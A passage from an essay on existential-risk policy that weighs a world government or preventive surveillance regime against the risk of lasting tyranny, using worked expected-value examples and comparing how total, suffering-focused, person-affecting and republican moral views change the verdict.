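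Conquest has a larger effect than rescue. When only one of the five powers is cruel, it can ruin four-fifths of the world by conquering the others, while they can rescue only the fifth it rules by defeating it. If both could happen, rescue would have to be about 3.3 times as likely as conquest for five powers to do better than one.

War could cause vast suffering even if no power conquered the rest. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a war that fills a quarter of the otherwise decent territory with suffering. The average share is then

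0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 14.5 percent.

Bargaining could help, much as rescue could, when the suffering is an easily avoided by-product. A decent power could pay an indifferent one to use painless workers, if it could check that the other kept its promise. This would be less likely to work with a sadist, and a ruthless power might create suffering so that others would pay it to stop.

The effect of imitation depends on what the powers copy. If copying is random, five powers are no safer than one, because they may all adopt the same bad idea. If cruelty makes a power richer or stronger, the others may have to copy it to survive, as hunter-gatherers had to copy farmers. If reformers can show that a kinder policy works, other powers may copy that policy.

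The example also assumes that a power's actions affect only its own territory. If each of the five had an independent 10 percent chance of spreading wildlife to hundreds of empty planets, the chance that at least one did so would be 41 percent, compared with 10 percent under a singleton. One compassionate power among the five could likewise help animals on planets that the others ignored, as long as the others didn't stop it.

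Finally, a single ruler might not have the same 10 percent chance of being cruel as each of the five. If world power attracted ruthless people and the chance rose to 20 percent, the average share under cruel rule would double. It would halve if the founders took unusual care and the chance fell to 5 percent.

### The facts that would settle it

The balance between attack and defense affects several of these results. Assadi suggests that if defense became much stronger than attack, perhaps because of the distances in space, each group could live as it liked without fearing a more competitive neighbor. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands lived this way before farmers had ships that could reach them. Strong defenses would rule out conquest and reduce the pressure to adopt cruel methods, but they would make it very hard to rescue anyone. Five well-defended powers might then resemble the ones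 in the example that leave one another alone.

The case for a singleton also depends on whether independent powers can restrain competition by agreement. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing in the 1970s by sharing out numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, with no outside authority enforcing the system. Governments have also limited the gases that damage the ozone layer. Assadi suggests that this kind of cooperation may be more promising than world government, which would increase the risk of global tyranny. But fishers can see a boat in the wrong place and scientists can measure gases in the air, while a computer full of suffering minds might look like any other from outside. An agreement about digital minds would probably need inspectors with access to the computers.

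Assadi gives a formula for the least chance of an evolutionary future, on the assumption that only world government, strong cooperation or strong defenses could prevent one. Suppose the chance of no world government is 70 percent, the chance that strong cooperation is also missing is then 60 percent, and the chance that strong defenses are missing as well is 50 percent. The result is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21 percent.

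Raising the chance of a world government from 30 to 50 percent would lower this by 6 points, to 15 percent. If a quarter of world governments became totalitarian, roughly Caplan's guess, the same change would add 5 points to the chance of a totalitarian world. The inputs to the first calculation are invented, and neither result measures suffering.

S-risk researchers have mostly looked for measures that don't require choosing between these dangers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide favors more international cooperation, more stable democracies and less polarized politics, and doesn't propose a world government. It cites work on political reform by Baumann and the philosopher Magnus Vinding, and Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* has a chapter on "Better Politics". Baumann also counts polarization and widely differing values as risk factors. A singleton could reduce such differences by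 helping people compromise or by crushing dissenters, but crushing dissenters would leave fewer people to object if its own values were bad.

The risk also depends heavily on which minds can suffer. If suffering requires a complex mind with a sense of itself, there may be fewer accidental victims, and more of them may be able to complain, bargain or escape. If very simple programs can suffer, a civilization might create enormous numbers of them without noticing. A program on somebody else's computer could not flee to another country, so its treatment would depend on whether anyone with power over that computer cared.

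## Weighing the two risks in numbers

Simple arithmetic shows what a government would have to believe for a worldwide protective regime to be worth building, but not whether those beliefs are true.

### The break-even point

Suppose the future can turn out in only three ways: a good future, with a value of 1; extinction, with a value of 0; or lasting tyranny, with a value of −k. If k is 0, tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. If k is 1, tyranny is as far below extinction as a good future is above it. If k is negative, tyranny is better than extinction. People will choose different values of k depending on their moral views.

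Let x be the chance of extinction and t the chance of lasting tyranny. The expected value of the future is the average of the three values, weighted by their chances:

(1 − x − t) × 1 + x × 0 + t × (−k) = 1 − x − t(1 + k).

A regime that lowers the extinction risk by Δx and raises the tyranny risk by Δt therefore changes the expected value by

Δx − Δt(1 + k).

The tyranny risk is multiplied by 1 + k because a tyranny replaces a good future, worth 1, with one worth −k.

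In an invented case, the regime cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 4 percent and raises the risk of tyranny from 2 to 5 percent. The change in expected value is

0.06 − 0.03(1 + k) = 0.03 − 0.03k,

which is zero when k is 1. The regime is worth having only if k is below 1. If k is 0, the gain is 0.03, and if k is 2, the loss is 0.03. Someone who just adds up existential risk would see it fall from 12 to 9 percent and approve, but this treats tyranny as no worse than extinction.

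### How small changes reverse the answer

The regime breaks even when k equals Δx/Δt − 1. The table shows how this changes with the estimates.

| Case | Extinction risk | Tyranny risk | The regime pays if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% → 4% | 2% → 5% | 1 |
| One point less tyranny risk | 10% → 4% | 2% → 4% | 2 |
| One point more tyranny risk | 10% → 4% | 2% → 6% | 0.5 |
| Half the protection | 10% → 7% | 2% → 5% | 0 |
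| A third of the protection | 10% → 8% | 2% → 5% | −0.33 |
| The regime makes extinction likelier | 10% → 11% | 2% → 5% | −1.33 |

Changing the tyranny risk by one percentage point doubles or halves the break-even value of k, and nobody can estimate the chance of something that has never happened to within one point. The last row applies if Tabarrok is right that the regime would raise the risk of extinction. A k below −1 would mean the tyranny was better than a good future, so nobody who preferred the good future could support the regime.

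The starting level of extinction risk doesn't appear in the formula, so a cut from 50 to 44 percent is worth as much as a cut from 10 to 4 percent. People who think extinction is very likely therefore have no more reason than others to accept a regime, unless they also think it would cut the risk by more percentage points.

The three outcomes also leave out disasters from which humanity could recover. Suppose the regime's 6 points of protection are really 1 point of extinction risk and 5 points of disasters that would kill a great many people but cost only a twentieth of the value of the whole future. The benefit is then

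1 + 5 × 1/20 = 1.25 points.

With 3 points of added tyranny risk, the regime would be worthwhile only if k were below −0.58, meaning life under the tyranny was worth more than 58 percent of a good future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would count those disasters as much worse than losing a twentieth of all value, and might still want the regime.

### Why protection has to last

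So far the risks have been single numbers, but a regime provides protection year by year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, humanity's chance of surviving a century is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

If the regime cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 percent for the whole century, the chance is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent.

But if the regime falls after 20 years and the risk goes back to 1 percent, the chance is only

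0.999²⁰ × 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 44 percent.

Twenty years of excellent protection adds only 7 points, because the remaining eighty years are as dangerous as before. To provide the full benefit, the regime would have to survive elections, economic crises and attempts to overthrow it for a hundred years. A decent regime that strong would probably also be able to stay in power if it became cruel.

The risk of tyranny also builds up over time. If the regime has a 0.1 percent chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, the total is 2 percent over 20 years and 9.5 percent over a century. When the yearly danger of extinction is 1 percent, a century of protection is still worth having as long as k is below about 5. If the danger without the regime is instead one in six per century, or about 0.18 percent a year, and the regime removes nine-tenths of it, the protection is worth having only if k is below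 about 0.6.

The danger may continue after the first century. If the regime disappeared after a hundred years and the old 1 percent yearly risk returned, humanity's chance of surviving both centuries would be 33 percent. If the regime instead kept the yearly risk at 0.1 percent for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would be 37 percent, the same as for one century without the regime. With a 0.1 percent chance each year of becoming a lasting tyranny, the regime would have a 63 percent chance of becoming one within those thousand years.

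### Whether the danger will pass

The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in one period, such as a century, from the *cumulative risk*, which is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk per century is a constant r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

Bostrom argued that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is right, but those lives are spread over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be below 2 in a million. Thorstad points out that this is around a hundred thousand times lower than many researchers' estimates of the current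 risk. Achieving the apparently tiny reduction would therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century, and every later generation would have to maintain it.

Thorstad describes this as a coordination problem between generations. People would have to make sacrifices that mostly benefit those who live long after them, and they have few ways to monitor their descendants or punish them for taking risks. He asks whether there are ethical limits on how a generation may bind later ones that had no say in the agreement. A regime that nobody could remove would bind later generations very effectively, but they would then live under lock-in.

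In an earlier paper, Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out how much a temporary reduction in risk is worth. Let v be the value of one century of human life. If the risk per century is always r, and every catastrophe is an extinction, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 999. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in this century alone is worth f × v, whatever the risk r is. A regime that eliminated the risk for one century would therefore add only one century's worth of value, because the risk would return to its earlier level in the next.

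The answer is very different if humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by very low risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during this period and 0.1 percent afterward. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1 centuries.

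A regime with a fixed end date could be extremely valuable if the danger were short. But a tyranny that outlasted the danger would also do the most damage in this case, because the safe centuries that followed would otherwise have been worth so much. If the danger never passes, the regime has to be permanent to do much good. Thorstad's formulas don't include tyranny, since he treats every catastrophe as an extinction.

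Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. He also doesn't expect a more united world to reduce the risk enough. A state with 5 percent of the world's people already has some reason to prevent extinction, and a government that cared for everybody would have at most twenty times as much reason. He thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than twentyfold.

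In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) reply that unity would change what states have to fear as well as how much their leaders care. Great powers take reckless risks because they have rivals. The Soviet Union built a biological weapons program that could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and in 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax. A world system that could settle disputes and build trust would remove much of the reason for such programs and make it easier to cooperate against pandemics and climate change. The system might be a world state or a union of states similar to the European Union.

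This is a good reply to Thorstad's factor of twenty, but it doesn't establish how far the risk would fall, which Jebari and Adler say is difficult to predict. They expect a world system to emerge within a few centuries, based partly on theories of international relations and partly on trends such as the growth of world trade from about 25 percent of GDP in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022. But trade can grow for fifty years without bringing a world system any closer, and the theories disagree about what form such a system would take.

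They also answer four objections: that a world system would reduce the risk too little, that it wouldn't be stable, that it would come too late, and that the Earth is too large for one power to dominate. The four don't include the objection that the system might become tyrannical. In the formula's terms, they argue that Δx is large and leave out Δt. They need the system to be stable because otherwise the danger would return, but an equally stable bad system would be a lasting tyranny.

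### Putting published estimates into the formula

The best-known estimate of existential risk is Ord's. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he puts the total risk over the next century at roughly one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten. The total also includes engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and an unrecoverable dystopia.

It would therefore be a mistake to use one in six as the value of x. Cremer and Kemp point out in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that journalists repeatedly report this figure as the chance of extinction. Jebari and Adler come close to the same mistake when they calculate that a constant risk of one in six per century would produce an extinction risk of 84 percent over a thousand years. Their arithmetic is correct, but Ord's figure covers existential catastrophes of every kind, including lasting tyranny.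 Counting all of it as extinction risk therefore means counting the risk of tyranny as a reason to build the regime that might cause it.

Ord estimates the total existential risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about 7 percentage points for everything else. A surveillance regime that didn't control AI could remove at most those 7 points, even if it worked perfectly. A treaty that stopped the development of superintelligence could in principle remove more.

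*The precipice*, as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, also warns readers not to treat these numbers as precise or completely objective. Ord meant them to "show the right order of magnitude". Order-of-magnitude accuracy is not enough for the worked case, because if the fall in extinction risk could be anywhere from 2 to 9 points, and the rise in tyranny risk anywhere from 1 to 9, the break-even value of k could be anywhere from −0.78 to 8.

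Other estimates of the danger are hard to combine with Ord's because they measure different things. Thorstad cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilization a 50 percent chance of collapsing by 2100, and a 2008 conference whose participants gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by that year.

Bostrom offers no overall verdict. A reader who halves their probability for the vulnerable world hypothesis should roughly halve the Δx that depends on it. But Bostrom doesn't estimate Δt or say how bad a tyranny would be, so readers can't tell from his paper whether the regime would do more good than harm.

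Stuart Armstrong compares the two risks more directly in *Singleton*, a LessWrong post. He thinks a world government would improve the outlook for most large existential risks. It would make nuclear war less likely, let countries follow one strategy against a pandemic, and make workable rules for AI and synthetic biology at least conceivable. His "one important exception" is the risk of a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance. Whether to support a world government therefore depends on how likely it is to become such a tyranny.

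Armstrong outlines how researchers could estimate this probability but doesn't estimate it himself. He would call a world government acceptable if it were at least as good as any developed democracy today, so that people who disagree about the ideal society could still work on the same question. Researchers would study democracies that became tyrannies and dictatorships that reformed from within, but not popular revolutions, which surveillance might make impossible. They would then build small models of particular processes, such as how governments enter and leave periods of repression, fit them to some countries and test them on others. Armstrong warns that researchers can easily make such models confirm what they already believe.

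Armstrong concluded from a quick look at history that dictatorships are not very stable, and that they are unlikely to get much worse after their first few generations of leaders. This suggests a lower Δt than many people fear, but he calls the picture very informal. He also knows of no good example of a large, recent democracy that was cut off from the rest of the world, which would be the closest match to a democratic world government. One commenter on the post doubted that Δx would be large either, because wars between states might become civil wars.

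He also advises against arguing too early about improvements such as government transparency. Suppose k is 1 and the regime removes 6 points of extinction risk, so that it breaks even at 3 points of added tyranny risk. A transparency law would then change the decision only if it lowered the added risk from above 3 points to below 3. Lowering it from 2 points to 1 would improve a regime that was already worth building, and lowering it from 8 points to 5 would still leave the regime not worth building.

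We can estimate Δt from Caplan's guesses. His overall 5 percent depends on how likely the world is to unite, but by his conditional estimates, uniting it would add about 25 percentage points of tyranny risk over a thousand years. If extinction risk in a divided world stayed at one in six per century for all that time, a very pessimistic assumption, the total would be about 84 percent.

With k at 0, a world government would have to lower the total risk by more than 25 points, to under 59 percent, which it could do by cutting the risk per century about in half, to 8.5 percent. With k at 1, it would have to cut the risk per century to about 4 percent, and with k at 2, to just under 1 percent. With k at 3, no amount of protection would be enough, because the government would have to remove 100 points of risk and the total is only 84.

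If extinction risk in a divided world were only 2 percent per century, it would add up to about 18 percent over the thousand years. A world government that added 25 points of tyranny risk would not be worth it even at k = 0. On Caplan's figures, then, uniting the world is worth it only if the danger is both severe and long-lasting, or if people find a much safer way to unite it than he expects.

### Cremer and Kemp's objection

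The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to deciding such matters by expected value. They accept it as a useful theoretical tool, but think it works worst when probabilities are very low and there is little evidence about them, as is usual with existential risks. A figure such as one in six sounds scientific to a reader who can't check how Ord arrived at it. The calculation also needs a value for each outcome, which can make one person's moral preferences look objective. In the worked case, the most important moral choice is the value of k, and anyone who prints the result without explaining k makes that choice for the reader.

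Enormous values cause another problem. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a man who claims to be a wizard offers a philosopher 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that a simple calculation favors handing over the wallet. By the same reasoning, an official who accepted Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives could justify killing ten million people to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. The three-outcome model avoids this problem only because it leaves out the people the regime would harm along the way, including everyone it wrongly arrested.

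Cremer and Kemp also worry about *response risk*, the chance that measures against a danger will themselves do harm. They note that the threat of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had higher death tolls, even after the researchers controlled for the disasters' severity and size. This might be because emergency powers do harm, or because governments use them most where ordinary services have already failed.

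They apply the same concern to Bostrom's surveillance scheme, which an authoritarian state could take over. They call it his "preferred solution", which overstates his argument, though an official looking for an excuse might overstate it in the same way.

Cremer and Kemp say governments could avoid choosing between surveillance and disaster by no longer developing certain dangerous technologies. Comparing the regime only with doing nothing can therefore be misleading. Suppose a ban on a few kinds of research would cut extinction risk from 10 to 6 percent and raise tyranny risk from 2 to 2.5 percent. If k is 0, the ban is worth 3.5 points and the original regime only 3, even though the ban reduces extinction risk by less. The ban's advantage grows as k rises. These numbers are also invented, and a ban would need some way to catch people who broke it.

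They want citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies to decide which risks are worth taking, since ordinary people would bear them. This would help with k, because no expert can tell everyone else how much worse than death a tyranny would be. It would help less with Δx and Δt, because an assembly would still have to judge how likely a plague is and how likely the people guarding against it are to turn on the public. Its members would have no better record of such events than Ord or Caplan.

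A common reply to such objections is that people who refuse to use numbers still have to choose. A government that rejects the regime acts as if Δx were smaller than Δt(1 + k). Armstrong makes a similar argument to people who would oppose any world government that lacked some feature they consider essential. He points out that some existing democracies probably lack that feature too, and asks whether life in those countries is so bad that human extinction would be better. If it isn't, he says, the discussion returns to probabilities and trade-offs.

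His argument works well against someone who rejects an imperfect democracy on principle. It works less well when the alternative to extinction is a regime that tortures its subjects for a thousand years, because some people would then prefer extinction. Having to choose also doesn't make anyone's estimates accurate, and people may trust a guess too much when it is stated as an exact number. Cremer and Kemp are also willing to choose. Their disagreement is largely about who should choose and how openly.

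Some comparisons don't require an exact value for k. Anyone who thinks lasting tyranny is at least as bad as extinction should reject a regime that would add more tyranny risk than the extinction risk it removed. If the regime would remove a hundred times as much risk as it added, it would be worthwhile for anyone with k below 99. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how bad people think the tyranny would be.

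## How moral views change the verdict

The preventive surveillance regime described earlier cuts extinction risk from 10 to 4 percent and raises the risk of lasting tyranny from 2 to 5 percent, so the chance of a good future rises from 88 to 91 percent. Of the 6 percentage points taken off extinction risk, 3 go to a good future and 3 to tyranny. For anyone who judges by expected outcomes, supporting the regime is like choosing a coin toss between a good future and lasting tyranny over certain extinction.

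People who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether to risk setting up the regime. Some add up everyone's happiness and suffering, while others count only suffering or only the people who will exist either way. Still others think the regime would wrong people even if it turned out well.

### Adding up all happiness and suffering

Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, counting misery as negative. For them, k (how far tyranny falls below extinction) is the total misery under the tyranny divided by the total happiness in the good future. The number of people in each future therefore matters as much as how the tyrant treats his subjects.

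In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each. That would be 10²³ people at a time. Suppose the good future fills all that space, while a tyranny keeps 10¹⁰ people on Earth for just as long and makes each life as bad as a good life is good. Then

k = 10¹⁰ / 10²³ = 10⁻¹³.

A total utilitarian would treat this tyranny as almost exactly as bad as extinction and accept the coin toss. But if the tyranny also settled space, with just as many people and the same misery, k would be 1 and the toss would be worth nothing. If those people were twice as miserable, k would be 2 and a total utilitarian would reject the regime. The verdict depends heavily on whether tyrants would settle space, which nobody knows.

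Bostrom also calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. If k is close to 0, the regime's net gain of 3 points would be worth a delay of more than 30 million years. By this reasoning, a few centuries of stifling but survivable surveillance would be a trivial loss if humanity was free afterward.

Many people find that hard to accept, because everyone now alive would have to make sacrifices for people who may never exist. If those people never exist, nobody will be there to miss the lives they would have had. Bostrom replies that the conclusion doesn't depend on utilitarianism. People who value friendship, beauty or noble character will reach much the same conclusion if they think more of these things is better and don't value them less for being far in the future. This gives more people a reason to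 protect the future, but it doesn't show that the present generation must accept every sacrifice, however large.

### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom has also proposed a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, that doesn't require an estimate of k. The name is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats tyranny and extinction as equal failures, so someone who followed it would support the regime however cruel the tyranny was.

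Maxipok also treats all successes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and co-author Assadi, shows how this can go wrong. They imagine that terrorists could soon kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral variety, making all of future civilization 5 percent less valuable. The expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, yet someone following maxipok would still choose the government.

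MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript *b* marks the baseline and *x* the action. The change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the rest is the value of making the surviving futures better or worse. For their world government, the two parts are +0.01 and −0.05.

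The same formula exposes a cost that the surveillance example has left out. Suppose the regime never becomes a tyranny, but permanent monitoring makes even the good futures worse by a fraction d. If tyranny and extinction both count as zero, the change is

0.03 × 1 + 0.91 × (−d) = 0.03 − 0.91d,

which is zero when d is about 3.3 percent. A permanent loss of one-thirtieth of the value of a good future would cancel everything the regime achieved.

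Maxipok would still be a safe guide if every future were either nearly worthless or extremely good. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it. The first is that any decent civilization may eventually reach something near the best future. But an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to change his mind. The second is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most surviving civilizations come close to it. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be, since one can always add more victims, so bad futures would vary enormously in value. The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, which would make everything else nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but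 point out that different groups may divide up space and use their shares differently, so the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

Readers defended maxipok in comments on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument on the EA Forum. One quoted Bostrom's remark that maxipok is "at best" a "rule of thumb", and objected that such a rule can't be false, only more or less useful. The same reader found a weaker assumption plausible: most kinds of lock-in that move us away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value, so they would count as existential catastrophes. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

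These are good reasons to use the rule for nuclear war or an asteroid. They are weaker for a surveillance regime, because a safe, decent and slightly stifling world is one of its likelier results, and the rule counts that world as a complete success. Cremer and Kemp object more broadly that the study of existential risk began with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most) among its main beliefs, so moral values are already built into its analysis of risk.

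### Counting only suffering

Negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and give no weight to happiness. Let s be the suffering in a good future, S the suffering in a lasting tyranny, and c the suffering in an extinction event. The regime changes expected suffering by

0.03s + 0.03S − 0.06c,

so it helps only if 0.06c exceeds 0.03(s + S). In other words, dying out would have to involve more suffering than the average of the good future and the tyranny.

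That is unlikely if a plague kills everyone quickly. If 8.2 billion people each suffered for a month, c would be about 7 × 10⁸ person-years. A thousand-year tyranny over ten billion miserable people would contain 10¹³ person-years. Even if nobody suffered in the good future, the regime would add about 7,000 times as much expected suffering as it prevented.

The good future may be even worse than the tyranny by this standard, since a huge civilization could contain far more misery although almost everyone in it is happy. A negative utilitarian would have a reason to oppose even a harmless vaccine against the plague, because the survivors' descendants would suffer more than the plague's victims. Most people take this as proof that something is wrong with the view. Happy people would have reason to complain if someone let them all die to spare a tiny minority of their descendants from suffering.

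A partial reply is that c can be much larger than it looks. Human extinction would leave wild animals suffering on Earth for perhaps another billion years, when a compassionate civilization might have helped them. An AI that killed everyone and then spread through space might create far more suffering than any plague could. These possibilities make extinction less attractive to a negative utilitarian, but they don't rule it out. If humanity could die out painlessly and nothing that suffered came after it, someone who counted only suffering would still have to prefer that to a happy civilization with a few miserable members.

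Milder views give happiness some weight. Suppose a good future contains 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, a tyranny contains 50 units of suffering and no happiness, and extinction counts as zero. If suffering matters w times as much as happiness, the two sides of the coin add up to

(100 − w) − 50w = 100 − 51w.

The regime is worthwhile only if w, the number of days of joy needed to make up for one day of equally intense agony, is below about 2. Someone who puts w at 3 would reject the regime but still want the good future.

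Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* describes an argument that nothing compels us to represent a harm by a finite number, so some suffering might outweigh any amount of happiness. Someone who held this view would compare only the chances of the worst suffering. But a good future spread over a million star systems would almost certainly contain some of it too, so the view could lead to the same conclusion as negative utilitarianism. A defender could claim that happiness can't make up for torture only when the torture is on a vast scale, but would then have to explain why it could if one fewer person were tortured.

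### Why Tomasik changed his mind

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has reached different conclusions about catastrophes at different times. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he argued that even negative utilitarians may have reason to prevent them, because most catastrophes would leave survivors. A pandemic or nuclear war could lead to more wars, and frightened governments might then race to build powerful AI without much concern for suffering. He thought such a race could make the future 10 percent to 1,000 percent worse than a cautious and cooperative approach would. He also feared that a technologically advanced dictatorship might take control, leaving fewer chances for people with different values to compromise.

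In July 2015, Tomasik added a note withdrawing his support for reducing existential risks that don't come from advanced AI. He had come to think that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, had a significant chance of killing everyone, compared with their chance of merely causing chaos and conflict. The expert survey he had cited in 2013 fits this concern. Its median estimates were 2 percent for an engineered pandemic that caused extinction and 10 percent for one that killed more than a billion people, a ratio of one to five. For natural pandemics, the ratio was one to a hundred.

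Tomasik kept a different view of AI because he thought most advanced AI systems would settle space and spread suffering whether or not humans survived. A suffering-focused person might therefore oppose a Panopticon built to stop plagues but support a treaty on AI. Tomasik called the original question "quite unsettled", and his own answer was sensitive to one estimate. He changed his mind between 2013 and 2015, with the same values, because he revised his estimate of how often a disaster would leave survivors.

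### Knutsson on imposing risks

The philosopher Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, also gives special attention to severe suffering. He asks who creates a risk, who bears it, who agreed to it and who benefits, but doesn't try to minimize total suffering.

Knutsson gives the example of driving fast to take an injured person to the hospital. This puts pedestrians in slightly more danger but may save the passenger from chronic pain, so it seems justified. Nobody should take the same risk only to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the extra pleasure a *pure benefit*, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose someone to extreme suffering, without their consent, for another person's pure benefit.

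If someone creates a risk of tyranny to make a happy future more likely, the future people who would live under the tyranny are almost certainly not the ones who would live in the happy future. The victims would therefore be harmed by a gamble that would have benefited other people if it had succeeded.

Preventing extinction also saves people now alive. Knutsson would treat their deaths like any other mass death, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, not because a species disappears. But he also sees something selfish in a generation that protects itself by exposing later ones to terrible harm. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. The regime fails this test because it raises the risk of tyranny by 3 points.

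Knutsson's standard may be too strict to live by. Saving a child's life allows the child to have descendants, some of whom may suffer terribly, as he recognizes. Yet hardly anyone thinks a doctor should hesitate for that reason. He can reply that he only demands a strong justification for such risks, and that there are ways to protect people without much danger to others. He recommends preventing the most dangerous wars, improving political institutions and helping victims of aggression defend themselves. If such measures weren't enough to stop a cheap virus, his approach wouldn't tell us exactly how much added risk of tyranny would be too much.

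### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Some people think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. They care about everyone now alive, and about anyone who will exist whatever we choose, but don't think we wrong possible people by failing to create them. On these *person-affecting* views, extinction is terrible because billions of people die, not because later generations never live.

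Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a rough estimate of that loss. The world had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died the next day, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years of life in total. Reducing the risk of this by 6 percentage points would save nearly 15 billion years of life in expectation, about two years per person.

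The benefit shrinks if extinction could come at any time this century. Let everyone have exactly 32.5 years left, and let the catastrophe be equally likely in each of the next hundred years. There is then a 32.5 percent chance that it comes while they are still alive, and if it does, it costs them 16.25 years on average. The expected loss is

0.325 × 16.25 ≈ 5.3 years.

Removing 6 points of extinction risk is therefore worth 0.06 × 5.3 years, or about four months per person.

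A tyranny that could also begin in any year would harm present people much less. Three percentage points of added risk would mean about two expected months under it. If a year under the tyranny was half as good as a year of freedom, the loss would equal about one month of freedom. The tyranny's later centuries would fall on people who weren't yet alive. If the regime stayed decent for 33 years before turning cruel, nobody now alive in this simplified world would live to see the change. Someone who counted only present people could then support the regime even if the tyranny that followed was horrific.

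But present people would have to live with the surveillance. If wearing a camera lowered their quality of life by 1 percent, the loss over 32.5 years would also equal about four months of life. So even slight discomfort at being watched could cancel the whole benefit.

The answer changes again if some people now alive could live for a very long time. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent. People who stopped aging could enjoy the good future for thousands of years, or suffer under the tyranny for as long, so the tyranny's length would matter to them.

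Many people with person-affecting views also think we have a duty not to create wretched people, even though they see no duty to create happy ones. On this view, the 10¹³ person-years of misery in a thousand-year tyranny count in full, while the happiness of the good future still counts for nothing. Three percent of that misery is 3 × 10¹¹ person-years, about twenty times the 15 billion years of life that the regime could save at most, so someone who held this view would reject the regime.

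The philosopher Thornley objects that, on person-affecting views, our obligations to someone can depend on whether they exist now or would have existed anyway. Suppose a woman suffers under the tyranny in 2200. The regime changed where people lived and whom they met, so without it her parents would never have had her. If her life is still barely worth living, it is hard to say on these views that the regime's founders harmed her, though she seems to have a serious complaint against them. A defender of these views can reply that the founders should treat whoever lives in 2200 as a person who will exist anyway, since somebody will be living then. This reply works for comparing a free world with a tyranny, but not for comparing either with extinction, since then nobody would be alive in 2200.

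### Whether being watched is itself a wrong

All of these calculations treat surveillance as acceptable if its results are good enough. Philosophers in the *republican* tradition (unrelated to the American party) think a person can be unfree even when no one interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Republicans call this condition *domination*. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that traditional republicans cared mainly about the free person rather than the free choice, though he starts his own explanation of domination with particular choices.

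People under the Panopticon are in a position like the slave's if those in charge can use the cameras as they please. Those in charge could stop anyone from meeting, organizing or leaving home, even if they never did. Horňanová (2024) goes further in *How to be free when the state is watching* and argues that a state can dominate its citizens just by being able to carry out mass surveillance. On this view, besides adding 3 points to the risk of tyranny, the regime makes everybody less free from the first day, including in the 91 percent of cases that end well.

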